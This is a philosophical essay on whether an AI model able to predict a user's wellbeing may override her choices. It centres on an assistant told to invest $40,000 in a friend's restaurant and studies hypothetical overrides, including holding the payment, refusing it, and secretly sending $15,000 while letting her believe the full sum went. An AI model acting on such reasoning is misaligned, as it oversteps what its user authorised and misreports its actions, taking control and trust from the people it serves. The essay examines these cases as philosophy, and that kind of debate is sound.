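# If deferring to people is justified by their wellbeing, may an AI that predicts better override them?

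## What is the contingency objection?

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. The usual example is a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets, and another is a doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient distress. Most philosophers who write on the subject start from a presumption against treating competent adults this way, but disagree about what supports it. One common answer, the wellbeing argument for deference, is that others should leave people to make their own choices because, and to the extent that, people's lives go better that way.

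The contingency objection is a reply to that argument. A contingent claim is true but might not have been. If wellbeing is the only reason to leave a choice to someone, that reason doesn't apply when she would be better off overruled, and anyone who could reliably identify those cases would have no wellbeing-based reason to defer to her in them. Philosophers first raised the objection in debates about laws and officials, and it now also applies to an AI assistant that knows a great deal about one person. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper proposing that developers build AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, asks when a system might acceptably resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, and leaves the question open.

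### Deferring and overriding

Deferring to someone means acting on her decision about her own affairs, possibly after advising her. Overriding her means replacing, blocking, delaying or secretly altering that decision for her own good. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on risks from advanced AI, uses "defer" in much the same way and adds that an AI system might defer even when it believes it understands better what is right or what people will later prefer.

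Overriding people is the form of paternalism at issue here. Gerald Dworkin, who gave the contingency objection its best-known statement, lists three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because it believes this will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. Lying to her counts as interference, and so does withholding information that she has a right to. She need not have objected, because a person who does not know what someone is doing to her has not consented to it.

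Suppose a competent adult tells her AI assistant to put $40,000 of her savings into a restaurant that a friend is opening. She knows that restaurants often fail, and nobody is pressing her. The assistant predicts, based on years of her messages and bank records, that she will regret the investment.

People already let software handle their money in roughly this way. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that customers of the brokerage Robinhood would soon be able to direct AI agents to trade shares and make credit card purchases. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) describes a service from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay from a user's account, within limits the user sets. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, warns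 in *GenAI* that such agents may exceed the authority a user gave or meant to give.

The assistant could send the money, or it could first tell the user what it predicts and why, then send the money if she still wants to go ahead. Both are deference, since even unwelcome advice leaves the decision with her. It could also hold the payment for a month, hoping she changes her mind, or refuse to make it, or send the friend $15,000 and let her believe it sent the full sum. These last three are overrides when the assistant does them for her own good and without her consent.

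Delay is the hardest of them to classify. If the user once switched on a setting that holds large transfers for a day, the hold carries out her own instruction. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of optimising language models for their users' wellbeing, answers the charge of paternalism on similar grounds, that users choose how much pushback they get and can override it or turn it down. A short hold to check that she has understood the terms is also fairly innocent. Philosophers call this soft paternalism. In Mill's example, a traveller is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and a bystander may stop him for long enough to find out whether he knows of the damage. Hard paternalism would keep stopping him after he has shown that he knows. The user with the restaurant is informed and acting voluntarily, so a month's hold on her payment is hard paternalism, and the contingency objection concerns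 cases like hers.

Refusing to make the transfer can count as interference, even though she may be able to make it herself. Coons and Weber explain why in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on paternalism. Someone who doesn't mention tonight's concert to a friend because he didn't feel like it has done nothing objectionable. But if he keeps quiet because he thinks she would be tempted to go, and shouldn't, he has done her reasoning for her. They draw on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, for whom paternalism means substituting one's own judgment for another person's, on matters within that person's control, in the belief that one's own is, or is likely to be, in some respect superior. By this standard, an assistant overrides the user if it declines because the restaurant is a bad idea, but not if it declines because it has no authority to make private investments. *Who Does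 Your AI Work For?* (2026), which proposes that conversational agents owe their users something like a trustee's duty of loyalty, discusses a smaller case in which a user asks which vape is best and the agent might refuse to answer because vaping is bad for her.

Quietly investing less is the clearest override of all, although an older definition might not cover it. Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) described paternalism as interference with a person's "liberty of action", and the user is still as free to act as before. *Internal and External Paternalism* widens the definition to cover interference with a person's decision-making, which fits this case better because the user cannot contest or correct a change she does not know about.

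All of this assumes that the assistant's motive is the user's own good. If it found evidence that the friend was defrauding his other investors, or that half of the $40,000 belonged to the user's sister, refusing would protect other people, and Mill's principle allows interference for that purpose. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* warns against too much deference on similar grounds, because a system running a city's electrical grid that obeyed one person's order to shut it down might kill many others. In practice motives are mixed, and a paternalist can often find a respectable second reason. Dworkin mentions a Rhode Island court that upheld a helmet law because injured riders might end up living at public expense, reasoning he thought very dubious. A useful check is whether the assistant would still refuse if only the user stood to lose.

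### Dworkin's argument

The objection has most force against people who judge conduct by its results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), act-consequentialism holds that an act is wrong if and only if it results in less good than some available alternative would have. Rule-consequentialism judges acts by rules, and judges the rules by the consequences of people generally accepting them. Utilitarianism is the kind of consequentialism that counts only wellbeing. Kantians, by contrast, hold that one must always respect the rational agency of other adults, so deciding for them is wrong even when it would benefit them. Self-determination theory, which belongs to psychology rather than ethics, treats autonomy, competence and relatedness (the sense of connection to others) as basic to wellbeing, so it is a natural source of evidence for the claim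 that deference does people good.

Dworkin was writing about Mill, a utilitarian who nevertheless held that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to coerce him. The word "never" struck Dworkin because Mill allowed exceptions to the rule against lying and the duty to keep faith, but almost none to his rule against paternalism. As Dworkin reconstructs it, the utilitarian part of Mill's case depends on an empirical generalisation that compulsion either fails to advance a person's interests or does more harm than good. Dworkin concluded that a consistent utilitarian can oppose paternalism only on the ground that it does not in fact maximise the good, and further evidence could always show that in some case it does.

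Dworkin thought that stopping a man from selling himself into slavery, taking heroin or driving without a seat belt may already be a lesser evil than letting him do it. The utilitarian argument therefore gives only a presumption against paternalism, which Dworkin called "a fairly weak one" on plausible assumptions about human psychology. He also found a second, non-contingent argument in Mill, and he preferred to justify some paternalism by what rational people would consent to. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Richard Arneson similarly finds Mill's utilitarian arguments inadequate to justify an absolute ban on paternalism.

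Coons and Weber argue that paternalistic acts may sometimes maximise utility, and that some may involve no loss of utility at all. So the act-utilitarian cannot explain why paternalism is always wrong, or even why there is always something to be said against it. They also observe that opponents of paternalism do not usually lament that it fails to work, and would not wish for a breakthrough in social engineering that made it succeed. An assistant that could accurately forecast one person's regrets would be a large part of such a breakthrough. If most opponents would still object to paternalism once such an assistant existed, ineffectiveness was probably never their main complaint. This is evidence about what people believe, though, and a utilitarian can answer that the aversion is a useful habit, formed in a world where meddlers are usually wrong.

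In 1972 the objection had limited practical force. Dworkin mainly had paternalist legislatures in mind, and a statute applies to everyone alike. Coons and Weber grant that officials are especially badly placed to know what is good for a given citizen, since they are not her wise friends. A personal AI assistant, by contrast, deals with one user and one decision at a time. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, proposes AI-powered "Choice Engines" that would help people overcome poor information and bias while preserving their freedom to choose. Brendan McCord's reply, Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, says that if the case for free choice rests on the chooser knowing more than anyone else, and AI removes that advantage, the case weakens. This is the contingency objection, though McCord opposes Choice Engines and thinks the case for free choice rests on something else.

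### The premises

Applied to the user and her savings, the argument runs as follows.

1. The only reason to defer to the user is that deferring makes her better off, and the reason holds only so far as it does.
2. In some cases overriding her would make her better off, with all costs counted.
3. A good enough predictor can pick out those cases.
4. So in those cases the assistant has no such reason to defer to her, and it has a reason to override her.

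"All costs counted" in premise 2 includes the loss of autonomy, because being overridden can itself make a person's life worse, however the decision turns out. The user may be humiliated when she finds out, stop trusting the assistant with anything important, or lose confidence in her own judgment. There may also be more ordinary harms, such as a damaged friendship. Premise 2 requires only that the money saved sometimes outweighs all of this, not that it often does.

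The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism notes one way to try to deny premise 2 altogether. If a person's good includes being respected as an independent agent, then whether an override leaves her better off is partly a question of value, which no measurement of income or mood can settle. That is right, but it justifies deference in every case only if the loss of respect outweighs any possible gain. If the loss has a large but finite weight, an override that prevents a bad enough disaster will still leave her better off. Treating autonomy as a good to be promoted also creates a problem for the anti-paternalist, because an override now may protect more autonomy later, as when it stops a man from selling himself into slavery.

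Premise 3 requires case-level prediction, meaning a forecast for this person and this decision. If some overrides would help but nobody could tell which, an assistant would have no basis for choosing when to override. An average over many investors in restaurants would not be enough, because this investor could be an exception.

The last step contains two claims. The first, that the assistant has no wellbeing-based reason to defer, follows directly. The second, that it has a reason to override, follows only if the user's own good can count in favour of acting against her will. Defenders of paternalism assume that it can. As Arneson (1998) summarises their argument in *Paternalism*, if one can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, examines an opposing position, which he finds in the philosopher Joel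 Feinberg, that a person's own good does not count as a reason for limiting her liberty, however great the good. Grill thinks this position unreasonable. It is hard to reconcile with the wellbeing argument, because someone who defers to the user for the sake of her wellbeing would have to say that her wellbeing counts when it favours deference but not otherwise.

### Three strengths of conclusion

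How much the argument shows depends on what else one accepts, but it shows at least that the wellbeing argument no longer supports deference in this case. This holds even if one doubts the "only" in premise 1 and thinks the assistant has other reasons to defer, such as a promise to follow instructions or the fact that the money is hers.

A stronger conclusion is that the assistant may override her. This requires that her wellbeing be the only reason to defer to her, and that nothing else forbid the method the assistant uses. Secretly reducing the amount to $15,000, unlike openly refusing, involves deceiving her, and deception might be wrong even where no reason to defer remains.

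Act-consequentialism leads to the strongest conclusion, that the assistant must override her, because complying would be wrong if some alternative produced more good. But refusing is required only if it would produce more good than every other available act, including both silent compliance and telling her the forecast before doing as she says. A prediction that she will regret the investment therefore does little by itself to show that the assistant must refuse. The assistant would also have to predict what she would decide after hearing the forecast and how she would react to a refusal.

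### Where the replies attack

In a review of Jason Hanna's *In Our Best Interest*, a 2018 defence of paternalism, Cohen reports that liberals complain that paternalism gives power to people who often abuse it and rarely use it correctly, and that even effective paternalism disrespects the person. The first complaint fits premises 2 and 3, and the second fits premise 1.

Some replies use evidence on wellbeing to deny premise 2, or at least to narrow the cases it covers. They argue that being overruled harms people more than the decision alone would suggest. Replies about forecasting deny premise 3. Both kinds of reply depend on facts that could change, and better prediction directly affects the second. There is also disagreement about how much human error matters. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, Sunstein (2026) describes one camp that thinks the evidence of irrationality strengthens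 the case for mandates and bans, another that thinks it justifies only "nudges" such as warnings and automatic enrolment, and a third that still opposes paternalism.

The Kantian rejects premise 1, holding that the assistant has a reason to respect the user's decision because it is hers. Even an accurate forecast that she will regret the decision does not affect that reason.

Kalle Grill's encyclopedia entry, *Paternalism*, lists several of Mill's replies, which bear on different premises. Mill's claim that each person knows her own interest best counts against premise 3. His claim that making choices develops character counts against premise 2, since every override would then deprive the person of some of that development. Mill also valued "experiments in living" for what they teach everyone else. This casts doubt on the "only" in premise 1, because the people who learn from the restaurant's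 failure may not include the woman who paid for it.

Rule-consequentialists can agree that wellbeing is the ultimate reason for deference, but they object to reading premise 1 as a claim about single acts. They assess a firm rule of deference, which an assistant does not set aside merely because it predicts that overriding the user would do better in a particular case. Such a rule could be worth having even if it sometimes costs a user $40,000.

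## What does the wellbeing evidence show about a single person's case?

Much of the evidence that people do better when others leave their choices to them comes from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have been developing since about 1980. This research generally favours deference, but nearly all of it concerns averages. The contingency objection is about exceptions, such as a user who may be about to lose $40,000 on a friend's restaurant.

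### From a need to wellbeing

The theory defines needs strictly, as innate psychological "nutriments" that people must have to grow and stay well (Deci and Ryan, 2000, *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*). A person satisfies her need for autonomy when she feels that she is acting willingly and that her actions are her own. Other people thwart that need when they pressure or coerce her.

Deci and Ryan identify psychological needs in the same way one can tell that plants need water, which is that plants flourish with it and wither if they go without it for long enough. A psychological need is something people do well with and badly without. Power doesn't qualify, because many people are psychologically healthy without it. They argue that autonomy is a need even for people who say they don't value it. One of their examples is a man who loses himself in playing the piano in the evening, but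 who would not enjoy the same piece if someone had forced him to play it.

If that is right, there is a reason to defer to people whether or not they choose well. Making her own decision can do a person some good even if the decision turns out badly.

*Self-determination theory and public policy* (Moller, Ryan and Deci, 2006) explains why policies that promote autonomous choice often change behaviour more effectively than coercion does, especially when one evaluates them broadly and over the long term. This claim is about averages, so it helps a legislature choosing one policy for everybody more than it helps an assistant with a single user.

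### How strong is the link?

The largest collection of evidence is *Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs and Their Relations With Motivation, Well-Being* (Slemp, Field and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 4,561 correlations from earlier studies, covering 881 independent samples and 443,556 people. It examines how parents, teachers, managers, coaches, clinicians and peers treat people, and how those people fare. In the paper, autonomy support includes offering choices, giving reasons for requests, acknowledging feelings, and avoiding rewards, punishments and words like "must" and "should".

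*Interpersonal Supports for Basic Psychological Needs* reports three measures of subjective wellbeing but no overall figure. The averages below come from the article, and the ranges come from its supplemental materials. Each range covers the middle 80% of the correlations expected across different populations, after allowing for chance and measurement error.

| Measure of wellbeing | Average correlation with autonomy support | Range across populations |
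|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.42 | 0.23 to 0.60 |
| Positive feelings | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Negative feelings | −0.24 | −0.47 to −0.01 |

Slemp and colleagues count a correlation above 0.35 as strong, so people with more supportive parents, teachers or bosses tend to be considerably more satisfied with their lives. The evidence from health care, where paternalism is an old problem, looks less clear. Across 11 health care samples, the correlation between autonomy support and patients' sense of autonomy was only 0.23, with a range from −0.08 to 0.54. In some groups of patients, then, more supportive treatment may not have gone with a greater sense of autonomy.

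It is harder to say how much of this is cause and effect. More than 70% of the studies measured everything at one time, and Slemp and colleagues say they took the direction of causation from theory. A manager might give more freedom to staff who are already cheerful and good at their jobs. But experiments that train people to be more supportive point the same way as the correlations, so the effect is probably real, though perhaps smaller than the table suggests.

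People who are supportive in one way also tend to be supportive in others. The correlation between autonomy support and relatedness support, which means warmth and interest in the person, was 0.68. Autonomy support alone predicted how connected people felt to others with a coefficient of 0.44, but this fell to 0.007 once the model included warmth and help with competence. Autonomy support remained the best predictor of people's sense of autonomy. Slemp and colleagues did not run the same comparison for life satisfaction, so some of the 0.42 may be due to warmth rather than autonomy support.

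These figures are also hard to use in defense of deference because supporting someone's autonomy is different from deferring to them. A teacher who lets pupils decide how to write an essay, but not whether to write one, counts as supporting their autonomy. An assistant that silently sends the $40,000 has deferred to the user without giving her much support. If it refuses, but explains why and acknowledges her disappointment, it has overridden her while doing several of the things on the list. Moller, Rigby and Oliver (2023) draw the same distinction in *SDT & Health Policy Workshop Post Script* when they discuss health mandates. They define freedom as the absence of requirements or constraints, and a person can be autonomous without it, for instance if she regards a rule as legitimate.

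### Nursing homes

Aged care ought to be a closer test, because staff there often overrule people for their own good. In *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* (2023), Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues pooled 85 correlations from 18 studies. The average correlation between residents' autonomy and their wellbeing was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.39).

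"Autonomy" in that figure covers several things, including the residents' own motivation. For autonomy support, the part other people provide, the average was 0.26 (interval 0.16 to 0.36). The results varied far more than chance would explain. About 43% of the variation was between results within the same study, and another 31% was between studies.

Bradshaw and colleagues also examined how feeling controlled relates to residents' wellbeing. The average correlation was −0.16, but it was −0.28 for psychological wellbeing and effectively zero (0.02) for physical wellbeing. These are again correlations, and the review found only two randomised trials. Programmes built around residents' autonomy reduced anxiety in one trial and increased physical activity in the other.

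The residents' own descriptions help to explain why control does harm, and why these numbers are weak evidence about careful paternalism. One resident reported that staff refused a trip to the toilet because the last one was only a couple of hours earlier. Some had to go to bed at six in the evening. Others described staff who put their own routines first, or who snapped at people for being slow. Very little of this is paternalism, since the staff were hardly acting for the residents' good. A measure that combines such treatment with, say, stopping a frail man from using the stairs alone will make stopping him look worse than it may be.

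Residents did not want to make every decision. Some were glad to hand over cooking, and one did not want to keep managing alone. Handing something over willingly is consent, so these examples don't support paternalism. But they suggest that what people lose when others take over a decision depends a good deal on which decision it is.

### Averages and cases

The benefit of deference in a decision is how much better off a person would be if others deferred to her than if they overrode her. Suppose we could measure it for every decision, and it averaged 0.3 on some scale of wellbeing, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.4. These numbers are invented, and the 0.3 is an amount of wellbeing, not a correlation like those above.

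If the benefits of deferring follow a bell curve with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, deferring is the better policy on average but still leaves the person worse off in about 23% of cases. With the same average and a standard deviation of 0.1, the share would be roughly one case in 740. The average alone is therefore not enough to tell how often deferring leaves people worse off.

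The table above shows how correlations vary between populations, such as schoolchildren in one place and office workers in another. Each correlation already summarises many different people, so the table can't supply the missing spread between individuals. The range for life satisfaction stays well clear of zero, but that doesn't show that deference hardly ever does harm. Even where the correlation is 0.60, some people might have been better off with less freedom.

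We can't count the people who would do better with less autonomy support by looking at who is unhappy. If autonomy support and life satisfaction are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.42, about 36% of the people who receive more support than average will be less satisfied with life than average. Some of them might have done better under a stricter boss, while others might have been even more miserable. A randomised trial would show whether support helps on average, but not how any one participant would have fared under the other treatment, because each participant receives only one.

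The effect of deference also varies within one person's life. The questionnaires in this research typically ask about a person's general manner, such as whether a manager listens and offers options. The user might be much happier with an assistant that defers to her about work, holidays and nearly all her spending, and still be better off if it overruled her about the restaurant.

A more basic problem is the comparison itself. These studies compare human helpers with one another, the more supportive with the more controlling. Nothing suggests that the controlling ones foresee the results of people's decisions any better. If they don't, their control imposes the costs of interference without bringing better decisions, and one would expect people to do worse under it. The contingency objection concerns a choice between deferring to someone and having a better predictor override her, and neither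 meta-analysis makes that comparison. (Whether an AI system could be such a predictor is a separate question.)

Someone who knows nothing special about a case should go by what usually happens, and people usually do better when they are left to decide. The evidence therefore gives a stranger or an official a good reason to defer. It gives a weaker reason to someone with reliable information that the case is unusual, much as a low rate of peanut allergy is no reason to give peanuts to a child who is known to react to them.

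### The cost of being overridden

A defender of the wellbeing argument can reply that if autonomy is a need, every override frustrates it, whatever happens to the money. Let *g* be how much better the override's result is for the user than the result of her own decision, and let *c* be the wellbeing she loses simply from being overridden. The override leaves her better off only if *g* > *c*.

Premise 2 of the contingency objection already allowed for harms like this. Self-determination theory adds a reason to expect one in every case and to take it seriously. The harm could also last. Deci and Ryan think that when others thwart people's needs, those people often adapt by complying, defying or giving up, and that these habits can frustrate the same needs further.

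Suppose the invented average of 0.3 and standard deviation of 0.4 now describe only the results of decisions, leaving out *c*, the wellbeing a person loses by being overridden. An override would help in 23% of cases if *c* is zero, about 11% if *c* is 0.2, and about 2% if *c* is 0.5. An assistant that ignored this loss would override people far too often, even if all its forecasts about money were correct.

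An override also has to do better than telling the user the forecast and letting her decide. If the forecast would change her mind, refusing the payment gains nothing and still leaves her worse off by *c*. *Autonomy-enhancing paternalism* (Binder and Lades, 2014) defends a soft paternalism along these lines, which aims to raise wellbeing by helping people become better decision-makers instead of deciding for them. But some users will understand the forecast and go ahead anyway, and for them the assistant still has to compare *g* with *c*.

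I think this reply defeats the case for most everyday paternalism, where the gains are small. But it defeats the contingency objection only if *c* exceeds *g* every time, and nothing in the theory implies that. Deci and Ryan claim that nobody can have a basic need thwarted or neglected without "significant negative consequences", but significant consequences can still be less bad than losing one's savings. Their comparison with plants also concerns lasting deprivation. A plant can survive a missed watering, and one refusal from an assistant that otherwise does as the user asks may do her fairly little harm.

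Researchers who work with the theory already weigh autonomy against other things. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that some control may be appropriate when residents have limited physical or cognitive capacities. Moller, Rigby and Oliver suggest that a health mandate can better satisfy a group's need for autonomy overall, even if it satisfies that need less for some members. Their example concerns protecting other people, so it does not justify paternalism, but it does imply that a large enough benefit can outweigh a loss of autonomy.

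How much being controlled harms wellbeing also varies. In the nursing-home data, feeling controlled had almost no relation to wellbeing in all-female samples, though that finding rests on only eight studies and may not hold up. In discussing climate change, Moller, Rigby and Oliver suggest that people may feel a loss of autonomy more keenly when they blame selfish people or corporations than when the cause seems impersonal or benevolent. By the same reasoning, a user might resent a refusal more if she suspected the company behind the assistant of protecting its own interests. An override she never noticed would cause no resentment, though it would raise other problems.

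The defender might answer that *c* rises with the stakes, since people care most about making the important decisions themselves. Being overruled about one's savings is surely worse than being overruled about lunch. But *c* would have to stay above *g* however large the loss became, and it is hard to believe that a user about to lose her home as well as her savings would always suffer more from the refusal than from the loss. Even if that were true of everyone, it would be a fact about how people currently react to being overruled, and an assistant that knew its user well might find ways of overruling her that she minded less.

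## Can an AI know better than a person what is good for that person?

Even if some overrides would benefit a user, an assistant has to be able to tell which ones. In the restaurant case, it must work out before the money is spent whether the override's gain, *g*, is greater than *c*, the wellbeing the user loses by being overridden. AI systems already predict some things about people better than their friends do, but most of those predictions are about what someone will choose or enjoy. The contingency objection requires a somewhat different prediction, of whether an override would leave the person better off overall.

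### Four kinds of prediction

| What the system predicts | In the restaurant case | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice | She will invest the $40,000 | Whether she does |
| Her enjoyment | She will like being part-owner of a restaurant | How she feels at the time |
| Her later endorsement | In five years she will wish she had kept the money | What she says in five years |
| Her good | Her life will go worse if she invests | Depends on what makes a life go well |

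The objection says that overriding her makes her better off, so it needs a prediction about her good. Predictions of her choice, her enjoyment and her later endorsement matter only as evidence for that. Predicting her choice supports the objection least, since being certain that she would invest would give an assistant no reason to stop her. Enjoyment is part of wellbeing on almost any view, but on most views it isn't all of it. She might dislike every meeting about the restaurant and still be glad she had helped her friend. Predicting her later endorsement comes closer to predicting her good, because she would weigh her enjoyment against everything else herself.

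The assistant also has to compare how her life would go if it sent the money and if it refused. Only one of the two will happen, as for anyone in a trial.

The assistant also has to do better than the user in the cases where they disagree, because when they agree there is nothing to override. Suppose that every decision has one right answer, that the assistant finds it 80% of the time and the user 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 38% of decisions, and the assistant will be right in only 63% of those. If a correct override gains as much as a mistaken one loses, each override gains on average about a quarter of what is at stake, before subtracting *c*.

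### How well people predict their own feelings

People systematically mispredict their own future feelings. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe an "impact bias", a tendency to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect one's emotions. People forget that other things will occupy their minds, and they don't foresee how quickly they will come to terms with a bad outcome.

So the user may well be wrong about how happy the restaurant will make her. But the same research weakens the case for stopping her, because she would probably recover from losing the money sooner than she expects. Her anger at a refusal may also fade faster than she expects, which would reduce *c*.

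In 2009 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues tested whether people predict their enjoyment better from someone else's experience than from their own imagination. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date, using either the man's profile and photograph or another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 women and eight men took part, and using the other woman's report halved the women's error. The study's abstract, reproduced in Bownds (2009), *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, gives the number of forecasters as 25. It also reports a similar result from an experiment in which 88 people predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them. The participants still believed that information about the event was the better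 guide.

The woman going on the date made the forecast herself in both conditions, and she did better when she had a useful piece of information. Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) therefore goes a little too far when it says that other people know more about our happiness than we do. The finding is a good argument for an assistant that tells its user how other people felt after investing in a friend's business, but a much weaker one for an assistant that refuses to make the payment.

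Gilbert and colleagues also said that another person's report should be a better guide than one's own imagination when people differ little and imagine the event badly, but a worse guide when they differ a lot and imagine it well. Other people's reports could therefore easily mislead a user with unusual reasons for wanting the restaurant.

Computers have done well at predicting taste, too. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that recommender systems predicted which jokes people would find funny better than strangers, friends or family did. According to *It's No Joke*, a summary of press coverage of the work, the study involved 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. But this comparison was with other people, so it doesn't show that a system can predict what someone will find funny better than that person can. Jokes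 are also an easy subject in one respect, because a person can rate a dozen in a few minutes, whereas the user may never have invested in a restaurant before.

### Language models and individual lives

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people do. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest that is open to people and machines and that no AI had won before. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August.

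The questions in such contests have a closing date and a public answer, so forecasters can learn from a long record of right and wrong predictions. There is no agreed answer against which to score a prediction that one woman would be better off without a share in a restaurant. Some of the relevant evidence is in conversations her assistant never heard or feelings she has never written down.

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four language models survey profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, while ordinary regression, a far simpler method, was off by 1.37. The researchers note that a shift of 0.4 points is comparable to the effect of unemployment or marriage, so even the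 regression's average error was more than three times that size.

The models in that study were least accurate for the least satisfied people, whom a paternalist would most want to help. They also underestimated how strongly a person's sense of freedom correlates with her life satisfaction. An assistant that made the same mistake about its user would set *c* too low and override her too often.

Those were small models, and better ones have since appeared. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, repeated the exercise with six newer models and 93,901 people. The models' guesses made people look more alike than they are. Among people at the same income level, the standard deviation of real answers averaged 2.17 points, while that of the models' guesses was between 0.86 and 1.64, or 24% to 60% lower.

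Guessing close to the average isn't necessarily a defect, because that is the best guess about someone you know little about. Powdthavee found that regressions trained on the survey's own answers also narrowed the spread. But a system that guesses this way is poorly suited to finding the exceptions that the objection depends on. More information about each person should help. Powdthavee cites earlier work in which it restored much of the missing variation.

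A high accuracy figure can hide the same problem. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports 93.8% accuracy using a Danish government survey of 19,000 people. The model's macro F1 score, which gives small groups the same weight as large ones, was only 73%. If 90% of a population were satisfied, a program that labelled everyone "satisfied" would be 90% accurate but would never identify an unhappy person. The Danish model did much better than that, but the gap between its scores suggests that it was weaker on the less common group. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where low average error often meant only that a model's answers stayed close to those of people in general. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

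None of this research tests how a decision affects a person. Powdthavee asked Claude Sonnet 5 a roughly similar question by changing only the stated income in 2,000 profiles. The model's prediction rose by 0.154 points for each step up a ten-step income scale. Nobody can say whether that is right for any of the 2,000 people, because the experiment didn't change their actual incomes. An assistant would have the same problem if it compared the user's life with and without the restaurant.

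An assistant with access to years of a person's messages has far more information about them than a survey profile provides. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that infers people's motives from their computer use. It can infer, for example, that a student who lets ChatGPT do her homework does want to learn the subject. Its inferences scored much higher for depth than those of an existing method (1.17 against −0.37, on a scale from −3 to 3), but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). The researchers then tested an agent based on the system with 12 people, observing each for at least four days. Across 140 ratings, the actions it proposed met people's underlying needs significantly better than the alternatives did. This is good evidence that software can identify needs a user hasn't stated, but it doesn't show that the participants would have been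 better off if the agent had acted against their wishes.

Medicine has come closest to using such predictions. A patient preference predictor uses the preferences of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would choose. A proposed personalised version would also use the patient's own emails and posts. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, mentions Schwan's suggestion that the personalised version might also help justify overruling patients who can decide for themselves, if their decisions conflict enough with their "more fundamental commitments".

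Schwan's suggestion is close to the contingency objection, but it requires a different ability. Predicting a patient's choice is a sensible aim when she can't make one. When she can, a perfect predictor would predict the choice she has made. To overrule her, a doctor would need to know what her deeper commitments are and why they should count for more than her decision.

For now, the evidence is best for small, frequent choices, where an override would gain little, and thin for rare and important ones. Still, an AI can judge some important choices without knowing much about the person. If the assistant learned that the restaurant was about to lose its lease, it could be fairly sure that investing was a mistake. But she would probably agree once it told her, so it would not need to override her.

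### An experiment in deciding who chooses

The objection's reasoning doesn't require intimate knowledge of anyone. In *Choosing Who Chooses*, Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2022) used five facts about each household to decide whether it should join an electricity programme, stay out, or choose for itself.

The programme ran in Japan for a week in August 2020 and paid households 100 yen for each kilowatt-hour they saved between 1 pm and 5 pm, when electricity is expensive to produce. Ida and colleagues randomly assigned households to three groups. They enrolled 1,486, kept 1,577 out, and let 807 choose, and 37% of those given the choice joined. They then searched for the assignment rule that would have produced the largest gain. The rule could use a household's income, how many people were at home on weekdays, how confident the household was about saving energy, and two measures of when it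 used electricity.

| Policy | Average gain per household, compared with no programme |
|---|---|
| Enrol everyone | 121 yen |
| Let everyone choose | 181 yen |
| Let the data assign everyone | 186 yen |
| Let the data assign some and let the rest choose | 477 yen |

The best rule enrolled 31% of households, kept 24% out and left 45% to choose. These figures take into account that a rule picked because it looks best in the data is usually worse than it looks.

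Letting a group of households choose does better than enrolling them all if those that would decline would have produced a loss, and better than excluding them all if those that would join produce a gain. Both conditions held in the group that the rule left to choose. Joining produced an average gain of 2,203 yen among households that wanted to join, and would have produced a loss of 742 yen among those that didn't. In the group that the rule enrolled, households that would have declined produced a gain of 600 yen, which would have been lost if they had been allowed to refuse. The result for the excluded group was less certain. Households that wanted to join would have produced an average loss of 738 yen, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1,795 yen to a gain of 319 yen.

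Someone who values deference only for its results would treat people this way, deferring to those whose choices carry useful information and deciding for everyone else. An earlier version of the paper, *Paternalism, Autonomy, or Both?* (2021), called deciding for people "paternalistic" and deferring to them "autonomous".

The programme wasn't really paternalistic, however. The "gain" was society's, measured as the savings from cheaper electricity supply minus the cost of running the scheme. All the households had agreed to take part in the experiment, and those the researchers enrolled could only receive money. The experiment illustrates the objection's logic but doesn't show that anyone would be better off if overruled.

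The explanation in terms of joiners and decliners also assumes that a household responds the same way whether it or the planner makes the choice. This is like setting *c* to zero in the restaurant case. The assumption is reasonable for air conditioning, and a statistical test found no evidence against it, but self-determination theory gives a reason to doubt it for decisions people care about. The comparison of policies doesn't depend on this assumption, because the trial measured what happened when households chose. A similar trial that measured wellbeing would include *c* automatically.

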